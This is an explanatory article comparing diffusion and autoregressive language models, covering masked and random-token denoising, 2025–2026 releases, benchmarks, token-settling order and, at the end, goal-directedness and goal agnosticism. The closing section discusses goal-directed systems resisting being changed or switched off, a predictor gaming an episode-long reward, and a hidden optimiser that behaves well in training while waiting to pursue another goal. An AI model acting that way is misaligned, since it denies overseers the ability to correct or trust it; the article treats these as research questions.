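# Diffusion Language Models: Goal-Directedness, Refusal and Safety Compared with Autoregressive Models

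## What are diffusion language models, and which ones appeared in 2025?

A diffusion language model turns a masked or random sequence into text over several passes, filling in or changing many positions in each one. Most chatbots instead use autoregressive models, which write left to right and choose each token (a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark) based on the tokens before it. Diffusion became the usual way to generate images some years before it worked well on text. In 2025, a few companies and university groups released diffusion language models that could hold a conversation or write working code, and the fastest produced more than a thousand tokens per second.

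Diffusion and autoregressive language models go through similar stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. Autoregressive models are pretrained on next-token prediction. The model receives the start of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could follow, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question instead of adding more questions. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

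In the later stages of training, a chat model also learns to refuse, which means declining requests that its developers trained it to treat as harmful, such as a request for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets the model to produce what it should have refused. Most methods for training refusals, and most jailbreaks, come from work on autoregressive models. Diffusion models generate text differently, so they might also refuse, plan or reason differently.

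### Training on hidden tokens

In image generation, diffusion means adding random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and training a network to remove the noise a little at a time. This doesn't work directly on text, because a word can't be made slightly noisier. The common solution, described in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), is masked diffusion, which replaces tokens with a special mask token. The paper dates the turning point to 2024, when such models began to match autoregressive ones at small scale.

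LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, is the standard example. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained it from scratch with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. For each training passage they drew a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hid each token independently with probability $t$. The model received what was left, on both sides of every gap, and predicted all the hidden tokens at once. Training then minimised this loss:

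$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H} -\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original passage, $x_i$ is its token at position $i$, and $z$ is the same passage after masking at rate $t$. The sum runs only over $H$, the set of hidden positions. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $p_\theta(x_i\mid z)$ to the true token at position $i$ given the masked passage. The logarithm is 0 when this probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability nears 0. The minus sign turns it into a penalty. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages, masking rates and the random choice of which tokens to hide.

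The weight $1/t$ keeps heavily masked passages from dominating training simply because they have more hidden tokens. For example, if a model gives every hidden token in an eight-token passage a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69 per hidden token. At a masking rate $t$ of 0.25, two tokens are hidden on average, so the penalties add up to about 1.39, and multiplying by the weight of 4 gives about 5.5. At a rate of 0.75, six tokens are hidden on average, so the penalties add up to about 4.16, and multiplying by the weight of 4/3 again gives about 5.5.

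Google's BERT, a text-analysis model from 2018, was already trained to fill in hidden words, but at a fixed masking rate, so it had no proper procedure for writing from nothing. Varying the rate over the whole range trains a model on every stage between fully masked and finished text. It also gives the loss a mathematical meaning. Nie and colleagues rely on a proof that the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the quantity that autoregressive training minimises directly. The loss also equals that of an autoregressive model averaged over all possible token orders.

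For instruction tuning, LLaDA's developers kept the same loss but masked only the answer, leaving the request visible. They trained the model on 4.5 million pairs of requests and answers, with no reinforcement learning afterward.

### From a row of masks to a sentence

To generate an answer, the LLaDA sampler (the program that calls the model repeatedly and selects which predictions to keep) starts with the request followed by a row of masks. The user sets the length of the row and the number of denoising steps in advance. In each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position at once. The sampler keeps the predictions with the highest probability and remasks the rest, meaning it turns them back into masks. If a step moves the masking level from $t$ down to $s$, the sampler remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions. The next step repeats this with more of the answer visible.

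Suppose the request is "Where did the cat sleep?" and the answer has eight tokens and four steps. The first step lowers the masking level from 1 to 0.75, so the sampler keeps two predictions and remasks six. The second step keeps two of the remaining six, and so on. The predictions below are invented, and a small square marks a masked position.

| Step | The model's predictions | What stands after remasking |
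|---|---|---|
| Start | | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | The cat sat on the window window ledge | The cat □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | The cat slept on the warm warm ledge | The cat □ on the □ □ □ |
| 3 | The cat slept on the window window ledge | The cat slept on the □ □ ledge |
| 4 | The cat slept on the warm window ledge | The cat slept on the warm window ledge |

The word "sat" appeared in the first step and then disappeared because the sampler had not yet fixed it in place. The doubled words appeared because the model predicts each position within a step separately, so two neighbouring blanks can both receive "window". The same could have happened in the last step, when two adjacent positions were still blank. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", a mix of "she sells" and "they sell". Using more steps improves the text because the sampler fills fewer positions at once, but it also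 slows generation. With as many steps as tokens, the sampler fills one position at a time and loses its speed advantage.

In LLaDA's loop, a token that survives one round of remasking stays for good. If the sampler had kept "sat" in step 1, no later step could have changed it. This is because every visible token in training is correct, so training includes no examples of visible mistakes to repair. Popular descriptions of diffusion language models as editors that revise a whole draft are therefore wrong for plain masked diffusion. Some developers address this by training the model further to overwrite settled tokens. Others change the sampler so that it masks a few settled tokens again, and Kuleshov and colleagues use "remasking" for this stronger operation. They compared methods on MAUVE, which scores how closely machine text resembles human text, with a maximum of 1. Plain masked diffusion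 scored 0.04. Sampling that remasked settled tokens scored 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66 with 4,096, compared with 0.76 for autoregressive generation.

### Random tokens instead of masks, and blocks instead of whole answers

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in 2026. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model by replacing tokens with others drawn at random from its vocabulary of 262,000, instead of masking them. Nothing in the input marks which tokens are noise, so the model has to predict the original token at every position, and the loss is computed over all positions. LLaDA's loss is computed only over the masked ones.

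Generation starts from 256 random tokens. At each denoising step, the model outputs a probability distribution for every position, and the sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Starting with the lowest-entropy position, it accepts tokens until their total entropy reaches a small limit, then fills all other positions with new random tokens. Accepted tokens can still change in later steps. Generation stops when the average entropy is very low and the most likely text has stayed the same for two steps in a row, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average. Between steps, the model also receives a condensed version of its previous predictions, so a guess the sampler discarded can still influence the next one. This is called self-conditioning.

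One of the team's demonstrations shows DiffusionGemma revising an answer. The prompt asks for $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$, with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which DiffusionGemma derives, wrote −1, worked through the sum, got −25 and appended a correction. DiffusionGemma's first denoising step also favoured −1, but the next gave −15, and the answer settled on −25 within five steps as the reasoning formed below it. This is a single hand-picked example, but plain masked diffusion could not have changed −1 once the sampler had fixed it.

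Most open diffusion language models use masks rather than random tokens as noise. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models typically train faster and predict text more accurately, while random-token models sample faster and are easier to steer towards a desired property.

How much text a model denoises at once is a separate choice. Basic LLaDA denoises the whole answer together, so the length has to be fixed beforehand, and the model pads short answers with end-of-text tokens. It also has to reprocess the entire sequence at every step, because any position may depend on any other, whereas an autoregressive model stores and reuses its intermediate results for earlier tokens. The usual remedy is to denoise one block of fixed length, append it to the text, and begin the next. Nie and colleagues already did this with the chat version of LLaDA, because keeping the most confident predictions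 across a whole answer produced far too many end-of-text tokens. Later models are also trained to generate text in blocks, and they reuse stored results for the finished ones. Blocks in the LLaDA family are typically 32 tokens long, while DiffusionGemma's blocks, which its developers call canvases, are 256 tokens long.

When a diffusion language model generates text in blocks, later words can shape earlier ones within a block, but the model writes the blocks themselves from left to right. It therefore doesn't compose a long text as a whole. In DiffusionGemma, a finished block, or canvas, never changes, and a long answer or a long stretch of reasoning before the answer spans many canvases.

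### The models of 2025

The table lists the main releases up to mid-2026. "Open" means that anyone can download the weights, the trained parameters.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | February 2025 | 8 billion | open | from scratch |
| Mercury Coder | February 2025 | undisclosed | closed | undisclosed |
| Dream | April 2025 | 7 billion | open | Qwen2.5 7B, autoregressive |
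| Gemini Diffusion | May 2025 | undisclosed | closed | undisclosed |
| MMaDA | May 2025 | 8 billion | open | LLaDA |
| LLaDA 1.5 | May 2025 | 8 billion | open | LLaDA |
| Seed Diffusion | August 2025 | undisclosed | closed | undisclosed |
| LLaDA 2.0 | December 2025 | 16 and 100 billion | open | Ling 2.0, autoregressive |
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | undisclosed | closed | undisclosed |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | 25 billion, 3.8 billion active per token | open | Gemma 4, autoregressive |
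| iLLaDA | June 2026 | 8 billion | open | from scratch |

LLaDA mattered because it showed that the method scales. Nie and colleagues compared it with Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, against LLaDA's 2.3 trillion. Before instruction tuning, LLaDA was level with LLaMA3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (65.9 against 65.4). It led on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (70.7 against 53.1), and trailed on tests of common sense. Because the training data differed, these scores cannot isolate the effect of diffusion. In a better-controlled comparison, the team trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of about 1.5 billion parameters each, with the same architecture and data. They also trained larger models whose sizes matched less exactly. Across six tasks, the two kinds of model improved at about the same rate as training compute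 increased.

The three other open models released that spring also had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The University of Hong Kong and Huawei made Dream by retraining an autoregressive model to denoise. MMaDA extended LLaDA to images as well as text. LLaDA 1.5 added a round of training on human preferences between answers, a method related to reinforcement learning. Because MMaDA and LLaDA 1.5 both build on LLaDA's pretraining, a finding that holds for all three is weaker evidence about diffusion in general than the same finding in three separately pretrained models would be.

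The companies marketed their models on speed. The start-up Inception launched Mercury as a coding model in two sizes, Mini and Small. Ermon, in *Introducing Mercury, the World’s First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model*, offered it to businesses through an online interface or on their own premises. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,109 tokens per second for Mini and 737 for Small on Nvidia H100 chips. In Ermon's comparison, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku produced about 60 tokens per second, and the fastest autoregressive models about 200. Mercury's quality was good for a small model at the time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, Small scored 25.0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 31.0. It did best at infilling, which means generating missing text between fixed fragments and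 is roughly what masked diffusion models are trained to do. It scored 84.8 there, against 60.9 for the best autoregressive model listed.

Google showed Gemini Diffusion at its developer conference on 20 May 2025. *Gemini Diffusion was the sleeper hit of Google I/O* (Goldman, 2025) described the presentation as a brief demo that got insiders talking. The model remained an experimental demo with a waiting list. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Diffusion*, lists a speed of 1,479 tokens per second after a fixed delay of 0.84 seconds. Willison (2025), a software developer who tried the model the day after the presentation, saw 857 tokens per second. On most coding tests, it scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest autoregressive models. It scored much lower than Flash-Lite on graduate-level science questions (40.4% against 56.5%) and multilingual knowledge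 (69.1% against 79.0%).

ByteDance followed with Seed Diffusion Preview, another fast coding model. *Seed Diffusion* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places it in the line of Mercury and Gemini Diffusion and reports a speed of 2,146 tokens per second on Nvidia H20 chips. A reader in the paper's online discussion pointed out that this figure meant little without the speed of an autoregressive model on the same hardware. The developers replied that Seed-Coder-Instruct reached 344 tokens per second in their own set-up, which makes Seed Diffusion Preview about six times as fast. The same complaint applies to most speed figures in this field, which were measured with different chips, prompts and numbers of simultaneous users.

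At the end of 2025, LLaDA 2.0 raised the size of open diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, converted Ant Group's autoregressive Ling models rather than training from scratch. They noted that an autoregressive model is already a block-by-block diffusion model with blocks one token long, so they lengthened the blocks in stages to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens. They trained at that length on a large body of text, then shortened the blocks to about 32 tokens for fast generation. Kuleshov and colleagues list the whole LLaDA family as trained from scratch, which is true of the first LLaDA but not of this one. The conversion matters when comparing safety because a converted model keeps much of what the original autoregressive model learned.

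### The line in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Inception announced Mercury 2, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Ermon reports a speed of 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, Mercury 2 took 1.7 seconds to produce a complete response, compared with 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on. Google DeepMind's team later tested Mercury 2 through its public interface and measured 600 tokens per second at high reasoning effort.

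DiffusionGemma followed on 10 June 2026, when O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced it with a promise of up to four times the usual speed. It allows the most informative comparison available, because its autoregressive parent is public and because the converted weights can still write left to right. The team's results in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, all with reasoning switched on, include these:

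| | DiffusionGemma, denoising | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |
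| Average tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 3,882 |

The first two columns use the same weights and differ only in how the model generates text. Denoising scores 15 points lower than left-to-right generation on the mathematics test, and only slightly lower on the programming and knowledge tests. These differences don't isolate the effect of the method, because the left-to-right answers were longer, and longer reasoning tends to help in mathematics. The final stage of training, which combined reinforcement learning with pressure to finish in few steps, had also pushed the model towards short answers. The developers say the model trails Gemma 4 partly because of that stage, and partly because its conversion was short and used less than a tenth of the parent's training tokens. Mercury 2's scores make it unlikely that diffusion itself is the obstacle, but nobody outside Inception can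 say what it would have scored as an autoregressive model without knowing its size or origin.

The speed comes from producing more tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights from memory. For a single user, an autoregressive model spends most of its time moving those weights to produce one token. A DiffusionGemma pass takes about three times as long, but it handles 256 positions and yields about 20 finished tokens. The advantage shrinks when many people share a chip, because the weights then serve many requests at once, and from around 32 simultaneous requests Gemma 4 has the higher total output. A year earlier, Brendan O'Donoghue of Google DeepMind said in VentureBeat's *Beyond GPT architecture* that diffusion models cost more to serve and that the first word appears later, because the reader has to wait for the whole stretch of text.

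iLLaDA, also from June 2026, went back to training from scratch. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, kept LLaDA's size and loss and raised the training text from 2.3 to 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, iLLaDA averages 63.9 over eight tests, a shade above the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B at 63.3. After it, Qwen leads by 77.1 to 67.1 on a set of seven tests. The developers put most of that gap down to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not, which is plausible but untested, and they say openly that they could not afford a matched comparison. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024, and autoregressive models have moved on a long way since. No diffusion language model has yet had the size, computing power and data of the leading autoregressive ones, as Kuleshov and colleagues concede, and Kuleshov, who is also an author of the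 Mercury paper, has no reason to understate how far the method has come.

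## How different is denoising from predicting the next token?

Training a masked diffusion model amounts to next-token prediction with the tokens in random order. Masked diffusion and autoregressive models differ more in how they generate text.

An autoregressive model gives a passage $x$ of $L$ tokens a probability by the chain rule:

$$p_\theta(x)=p_\theta(x_1)\,p_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p_\theta(x_L\mid x_1,\dots,x_{L-1})$$

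An autoregressive model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the next-token loss.

The chain rule holds in any order. The probability of "New York" is the probability that the first word is "New" times the probability that "York" follows it. It is also the probability that the second word is "York" times the probability that "New" precedes it. An any-order autoregressive model learns all such orders with one network. Training draws a random order $\pi$, in which $\pi(1)$ is the position to predict first, and minimises:

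$$\text{loss}_{\text{any order}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{l=1}^{L}-\log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi(l)}\mid x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(l-1)}\big)\right]$$

### Why the two losses are equal

Ou, Nie and colleagues proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) that the masked-diffusion loss equals this any-order loss. Several of them later built LLaDA. The core of the proof has three steps.

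The first step works out how much each pattern of masks counts. At masking rate $t$, a particular set $H$ of $k$ hidden tokens comes up with probability $t^k(1-t)^{L-k}$, because masking has to hit those $k$ tokens and miss the other $L-k$. The loss multiplies this by $1/t$ and averages over all rates between 0 and 1, so the total weight on $H$ is:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\,t^k(1-t)^{L-k}\,dt=\frac{(k-1)!\,(L-k)!}{L!}=\frac{1}{k\binom{L}{k}}$$

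The second step reads this weight as two averages. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ tokens out of $L$, so dividing by that number averages over all sets of size $k$. Dividing by $k$ averages over the hidden tokens within a set. The masking rate has dropped out, and with $z$ again standing for the masked passage, the loss becomes:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{|H|=k}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in H}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z)\right]$$

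For the third step, suppose we reveal the passage one token at a time in random order. When $k$ tokens are still hidden, they form a random set of size $k$, and the next one we reveal is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected penalty therefore equals the term for $k$ in the sum. Each token is revealed once as $k$ falls from $L$ to $1$, so the whole sum is the any-order loss.

We can check this with the two-word passage "New York". When both words are hidden, the term is half the penalty for predicting "New" plus half the penalty for predicting "York", each with no context. When one word is hidden, the term is half the penalty for predicting "York" from "New" plus half the penalty for predicting "New" from "York". The two terms add up to the average of the left-to-right loss and the right-to-left loss.

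Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, derived the same sum over $k$. They also proved that the best possible network does not need the masking rate as an input, since the visible tokens already contain all the relevant information. A matching equivalence holds for sampling, because with infinitely many denoising steps the sampler fills in one randomly chosen position at a time. In some earlier results, masked diffusion seemed to write better than autoregressive models, and the paper traced some of these to rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The errors made the sampler favour likely tokens, which raised its scores and made the text less varied.

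Ou and colleagues tested the theory on networks the size of GPT-2, an autoregressive model from 2019. They trained the same network with four versions of the loss that are equal in theory, including the any-order one. On the WikiText2 test, the larger networks reached perplexities between 29.2 and 30.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Ou and colleagues attribute the small differences to noise in training.

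The losses are equal, but a real network may still learn different things from different orders. For example, it may give "New York" one probability when it starts from "New" and another when it starts from "York". Ou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest viewing the network as an ensemble of autoregressive models with different orders. Learning every order may also take more computation. Nie and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood, though they point out that diffusion models are scored on a bound instead of the likelihood itself.

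The proof covers only masks, and the equivalence with random orders doesn't carry over in this simple form to the random-token noise that DiffusionGemma uses. In theory, though, knowing the probability of each original token given the noisy text is enough to reverse the noise and recover the same distribution of text.

### The cost of settling several tokens at once

A masked diffusion model that fills in one token per step follows the chain rule of probability exactly. Filling in several tokens per step is faster, but the model then samples each one without conditioning on the others filled in during that step.

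Suppose a sentence begins "She moved to" and has two blanks left. In the training text, it ends with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A perfectly trained model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first blank, and does the same for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. The table shows what happens when the sampler draws from these probabilities.

| Ending | Training text | Both blanks in one step | Two successive steps |
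|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the model fills both blanks at once, it produces a mismatched pair half the time. Using two steps prevents this, because once "New" is filled in, the model gives "York" a probability of 1 for the second word.

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower limit on the error from filling in a group of tokens at once. However well the model predicts each position, the error is at least the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus the entropy of the group as a whole. In the example, each blank has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, because there are only two real endings. The error is therefore at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the tokens don't depend on one another,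 the difference is zero and filling them in at once adds no error.

This is why samplers accept confident predictions first. DiffusionGemma, for instance, limits total entropy to 0.1. Each blank in the example has an entropy of 0.69 on that scale, so the sampler would accept only one word and could then choose the second to match it in the next step. A sampler that accepts a fixed number of tokens per step has no such limit. *SetCommit* (2026) points out that the usual ranking scores each position separately, so it can pick a cluster of neighbours that still depend on one another. The paper proposes choosing positions jointly instead.

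Zhong and colleagues ran eight diffusion language models on 58 benchmarks and found that they trailed autoregressive models of similar size. The ones that came closest used small blocks. OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion did best with blocks of four tokens and one token settled per step, which gives up parallel generation. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the independence error, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the models also differ in training, and the error depends on how many tokens settle together, not on block length. A model that settles one token per step has no independence error, so any remaining gap must have another cause.

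The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* provides a better test because it varies the number of steps while keeping the weights constant. Before the final training stage, scores kept rising up to 192 steps per canvas of 256 tokens, which is close to generating one token at a time. After that stage, scores improved little beyond 48 steps. The training had made the model's predictions much more certain, so choosing several tokens in the same step reduced quality less. In the city example, an extreme case would be a model that always wrote "New York", which would avoid mismatches but never produce "Los Angeles".

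Taking more steps or requiring more certainty reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Google DeepMind researcher Dieleman (2026) says developers run into it when they try to cut the number of steps. With a single step, a model that denoises tokens in this way cannot capture any dependence between them. He sees this as the main reason for renewed interest in continuous diffusion, which adds noise to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. Those numbers can change together, so in theory even one step can produce words that fit together.

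### What denoising makes possible

Masked diffusion models can use context from both sides of a gap. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position gathers information from others through an operation called attention. An autoregressive transformer has a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions. LLaDA has no causal mask. Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at recalling the line before a given line of a poem, a task on which left-to-right training helps little.

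The loss doesn't require bidirectional attention. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* describes a GPT-style model that predicts words in many orders and was built to separate the effects of the training objective and the architecture. Some diffusion models also mix causal and bidirectional attention. DiffusionGemma uses a causal mask for the prompt and its finished canvases, and bidirectional attention only within the canvas it is denoising.

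A diffusion model can fill in tokens in any order, so it can start wherever the answer is clearest. On Sudoku puzzles, Zhong and colleagues found that diffusion models tended to fill in the easier blanks first. An autoregressive model has to write the top-left blank before the rest, unless it first works out the solution in separate text. However, standard masked diffusion can't make a gap longer, because the number of masks is fixed in advance. *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the method so that the model can also insert tokens.

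Revision of settled tokens is the ability people most often credit to diffusion in general, and only some models have it:

| Model | Can a settled token change? | What never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive models | no | everything already written |
| LLaDA, LLaDA 2.0 and Dream, with their standard samplers | no | every settled token |
| Masked diffusion with a sampler that remasks settled tokens | yes | finished blocks, if it writes in blocks |
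| DiffusionGemma | yes, within the current canvas | finished canvases |

In plain masked diffusion, a mismatch such as "New Angeles" is permanent, just as a wrong word is in an autoregressive model. Either model can still write a correction later in the text if there is room. Outsiders can't check Mercury or Gemini Diffusion in the same way, because their developers have not released the weights.

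### The order in which tokens settle

A model that can write in any order may still go mostly from left to right. Researchers measure this with Kendall's $\tau$ (tau), which compares every pair of tokens in an answer:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{L(L-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which the token further left settled first, $D$ is the number in which the token further right did, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Strict left-to-right writing scores 1, and an order unrelated to position scores about 0. If no two tokens settled at the same time, a score of 0.5 would mean that three quarters of the pairs settled from left to right.

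Zhong and colleagues found that in the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA 2.0, $\tau$ within blocks was above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and code, and lower on language understanding and tool use. It dropped in the last block of an answer, because the model tended to settle the end-of-text tokens first and then fill in what came before them. The tokens it settled together were mostly predictable, such as line breaks, punctuation, code formatting and stock phrases. This fits the theory, since such tokens depend much more on the surrounding text than on each other. The model settled more tokens per step in correct answers than in incorrect ones, perhaps because easier questions make both parallelism and correct answers more likely. But it also settled five to seven times as many tokens per step as usual when it got stuck repeating itself.

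DiffusionGemma is less orderly. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded which positions its sampler accepted at each step, without changing the weights or the sampling. They ran 20 prompts from each of six categories, repeating each prompt five times, and used a version of $\tau$ that corrects for tokens accepted together.

| Task | $\tau$ | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
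|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON, a structured data format | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

On most tasks the model tends to settle tokens from left to right, but it doesn't follow that order closely. The order is clearer across larger stretches of text. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the mathematics answers into chunks of four tokens and compared the order of the chunks, $\tau$ was 0.59. With chunks of 64, it was 0.91. The model works roughly from the beginning of a canvas to the end, filling in much of the detail out of order or simultaneously. In JSON, where the format fixes most of the text beforehand, nearly three quarters of all token pairs settled in the same step. The remaining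 pairs split almost evenly between the two directions, so a token's position had almost no bearing on when it settled.

Asaria and colleagues call DiffusionGemma a masked model, but it uses random tokens. This mistake affects how to interpret their count of revisions, though not the order they recorded. In 600 answers, they found 4,524 cases in which an accepted position later lost its acceptance, an average of 7.5 per answer, although 220 answers had none. The count omits cases in which the sampler replaced one accepted token directly with another, which random-token diffusion allows. Revision is therefore more common than the count indicates, but we don't know by how much.

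They also checked whether the model's confidence predicts correct answers. In mathematics, given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model was more confident in the correct answer's tokens about 75% of the time. On factual questions the figure was 47%, no better than chance, though the model made only nine factual errors in that test. A sampler that settles high-confidence tokens first can therefore settle a false fact early.

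It is unclear why these models tend to generate text from left to right. Both LLaDA 2.0 and DiffusionGemma started out as autoregressive models, so they may have inherited this tendency. It may also come from language itself. The work on any-order GPT found that natural language still benefits strongly from its usual order, even when the training objective allows others. Taking the same measurements on a diffusion model trained from scratch would help separate the two explanations.

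DiffusionGemma can also write strictly from left to right when its weights run in the original Gemma 4 architecture with a causal mask. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the same weights score 96.3 by denoising and 96.6 from left to right, compared with 96.7 for Gemma 4. The gap is wider on harder problems, but the model can still predict the next token after its conversion to diffusion. The fine-tuning software released with the model trains both abilities together by adding the next-token loss to the denoising loss.

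### Where a difference in safety could come from

If an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model both learned the same training text perfectly and generated one token at a time, any given answer would be equally likely from either model. This includes harmful answers, refusals and answers that show signs of pursuing a goal. Neither training objective favours safe text over unsafe text. A difference in safety between real models must therefore come from how they sample, which tokens they can attend to, which data they trained on, or what reward they received afterwards. Real networks learn imperfectly, and these choices also affect which errors they make.

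Even when a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive model define the same distribution, how they sample from it can matter a great deal. If a user fixes the last sentence of an answer and asks for the beginning, both models define a probability for every possible beginning. The diffusion model can fill in the gap directly, whereas a standard autoregressive model has no efficient way to sample from those probabilities. Users of the diffusion model can therefore get answers that would rarely come up in ordinary left-to-right use.

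Comparing two separately trained models mixes all these causes. DiffusionGemma allows a narrower comparison because it can write by denoising or from left to right using the same weights, which share one training history. If it refused more requests in one mode than in the other, the most likely causes would be sampling and attention. Reward could still contribute, because the last training stage rewarded answers the model produced by denoising, and what it learned may carry over only partly to left-to-right writing.

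## Why would denoising make a model more or less goal-directed?

A system is goal-directed to the degree that we can explain its behaviour, across varied circumstances, as the pursuit of particular outcomes. A chess program is goal-directed because its moves tend towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. Strong goal-directedness worries safety researchers because most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from changing it or switching it off.

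The order in which a model writes has little to do with whether it has goals. The training objective matters more, as do the conditions that a user or developer adds when the model generates text. Denoising itself gives inconclusive reasons to expect either more or less goal-directedness. A denoising model can shape the beginning of a text to fit the end, as planners do, but it composes the whole text at once and so doesn't seem to choose one action after another, as agents do.

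### Goal agnosticism

In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a researcher who writes as porby argues that a very capable language model could have no goals of its own. A goal-agnostic system meets two conditions:

- It has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. The utility function that best describes it (a score for how much an agent values each outcome) values only giving certain outputs for certain inputs.
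- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

To show why the definition needs both conditions, porby imagines a machine with a switch between two programs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to cause as much harm as possible. The machine has no preference that holds in both positions, but it is disastrous in one of them. A large language model is like a switch with an enormous number of positions, because everything in the prompt helps to set it, and porby thinks someone would have to search hard to find a DevilBot among them.

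The argument for expecting this from prediction is that training weakens a preference wherever it makes predictions worse. Suppose a model learns to predict one chess player and one player of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects the model's predictions for ordinary chess, those predictions get worse, and training weakens the effect. The same preference improves predictions for antichess, so training keeps it only for that game. Almost no preference about the world would improve predictions for all of the millions of writers, programs and data logs that a model learns to predict.

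A predictor might still come to favour text that is easy to predict, for example by choosing a dull word now so that the next words are easier to guess. In ordinary training, this would reduce accuracy on the current token without any later benefit. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its total number of correct predictions over a whole episode could increase its reward this way.

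A goal-agnostic model can still imitate a character who has goals. If it continues a game between strong chess players, its moves make sense only as attempts to win, and the imitated player has preferences about the board. porby accepts that such characters can be dangerous, and that optimising one hard without great care "will probably not end well". porby claims only that something must introduce the danger, such as the prompt, the fine-tuning or the software that turns the character's words into actions.

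Several kinds of training would break goal agnosticism. A model that learned only to predict one person would take on that person's preferences, because it would have no other data to counteract them. Heavy reinforcement learning for a rare and distant reward does not determine which goals the model learns along the way. porby also considers a hidden optimiser that predicts well during training while it waits to pursue something else, but thinks this unlikely because training would gradually remove the early versions before they became capable enough to hide.

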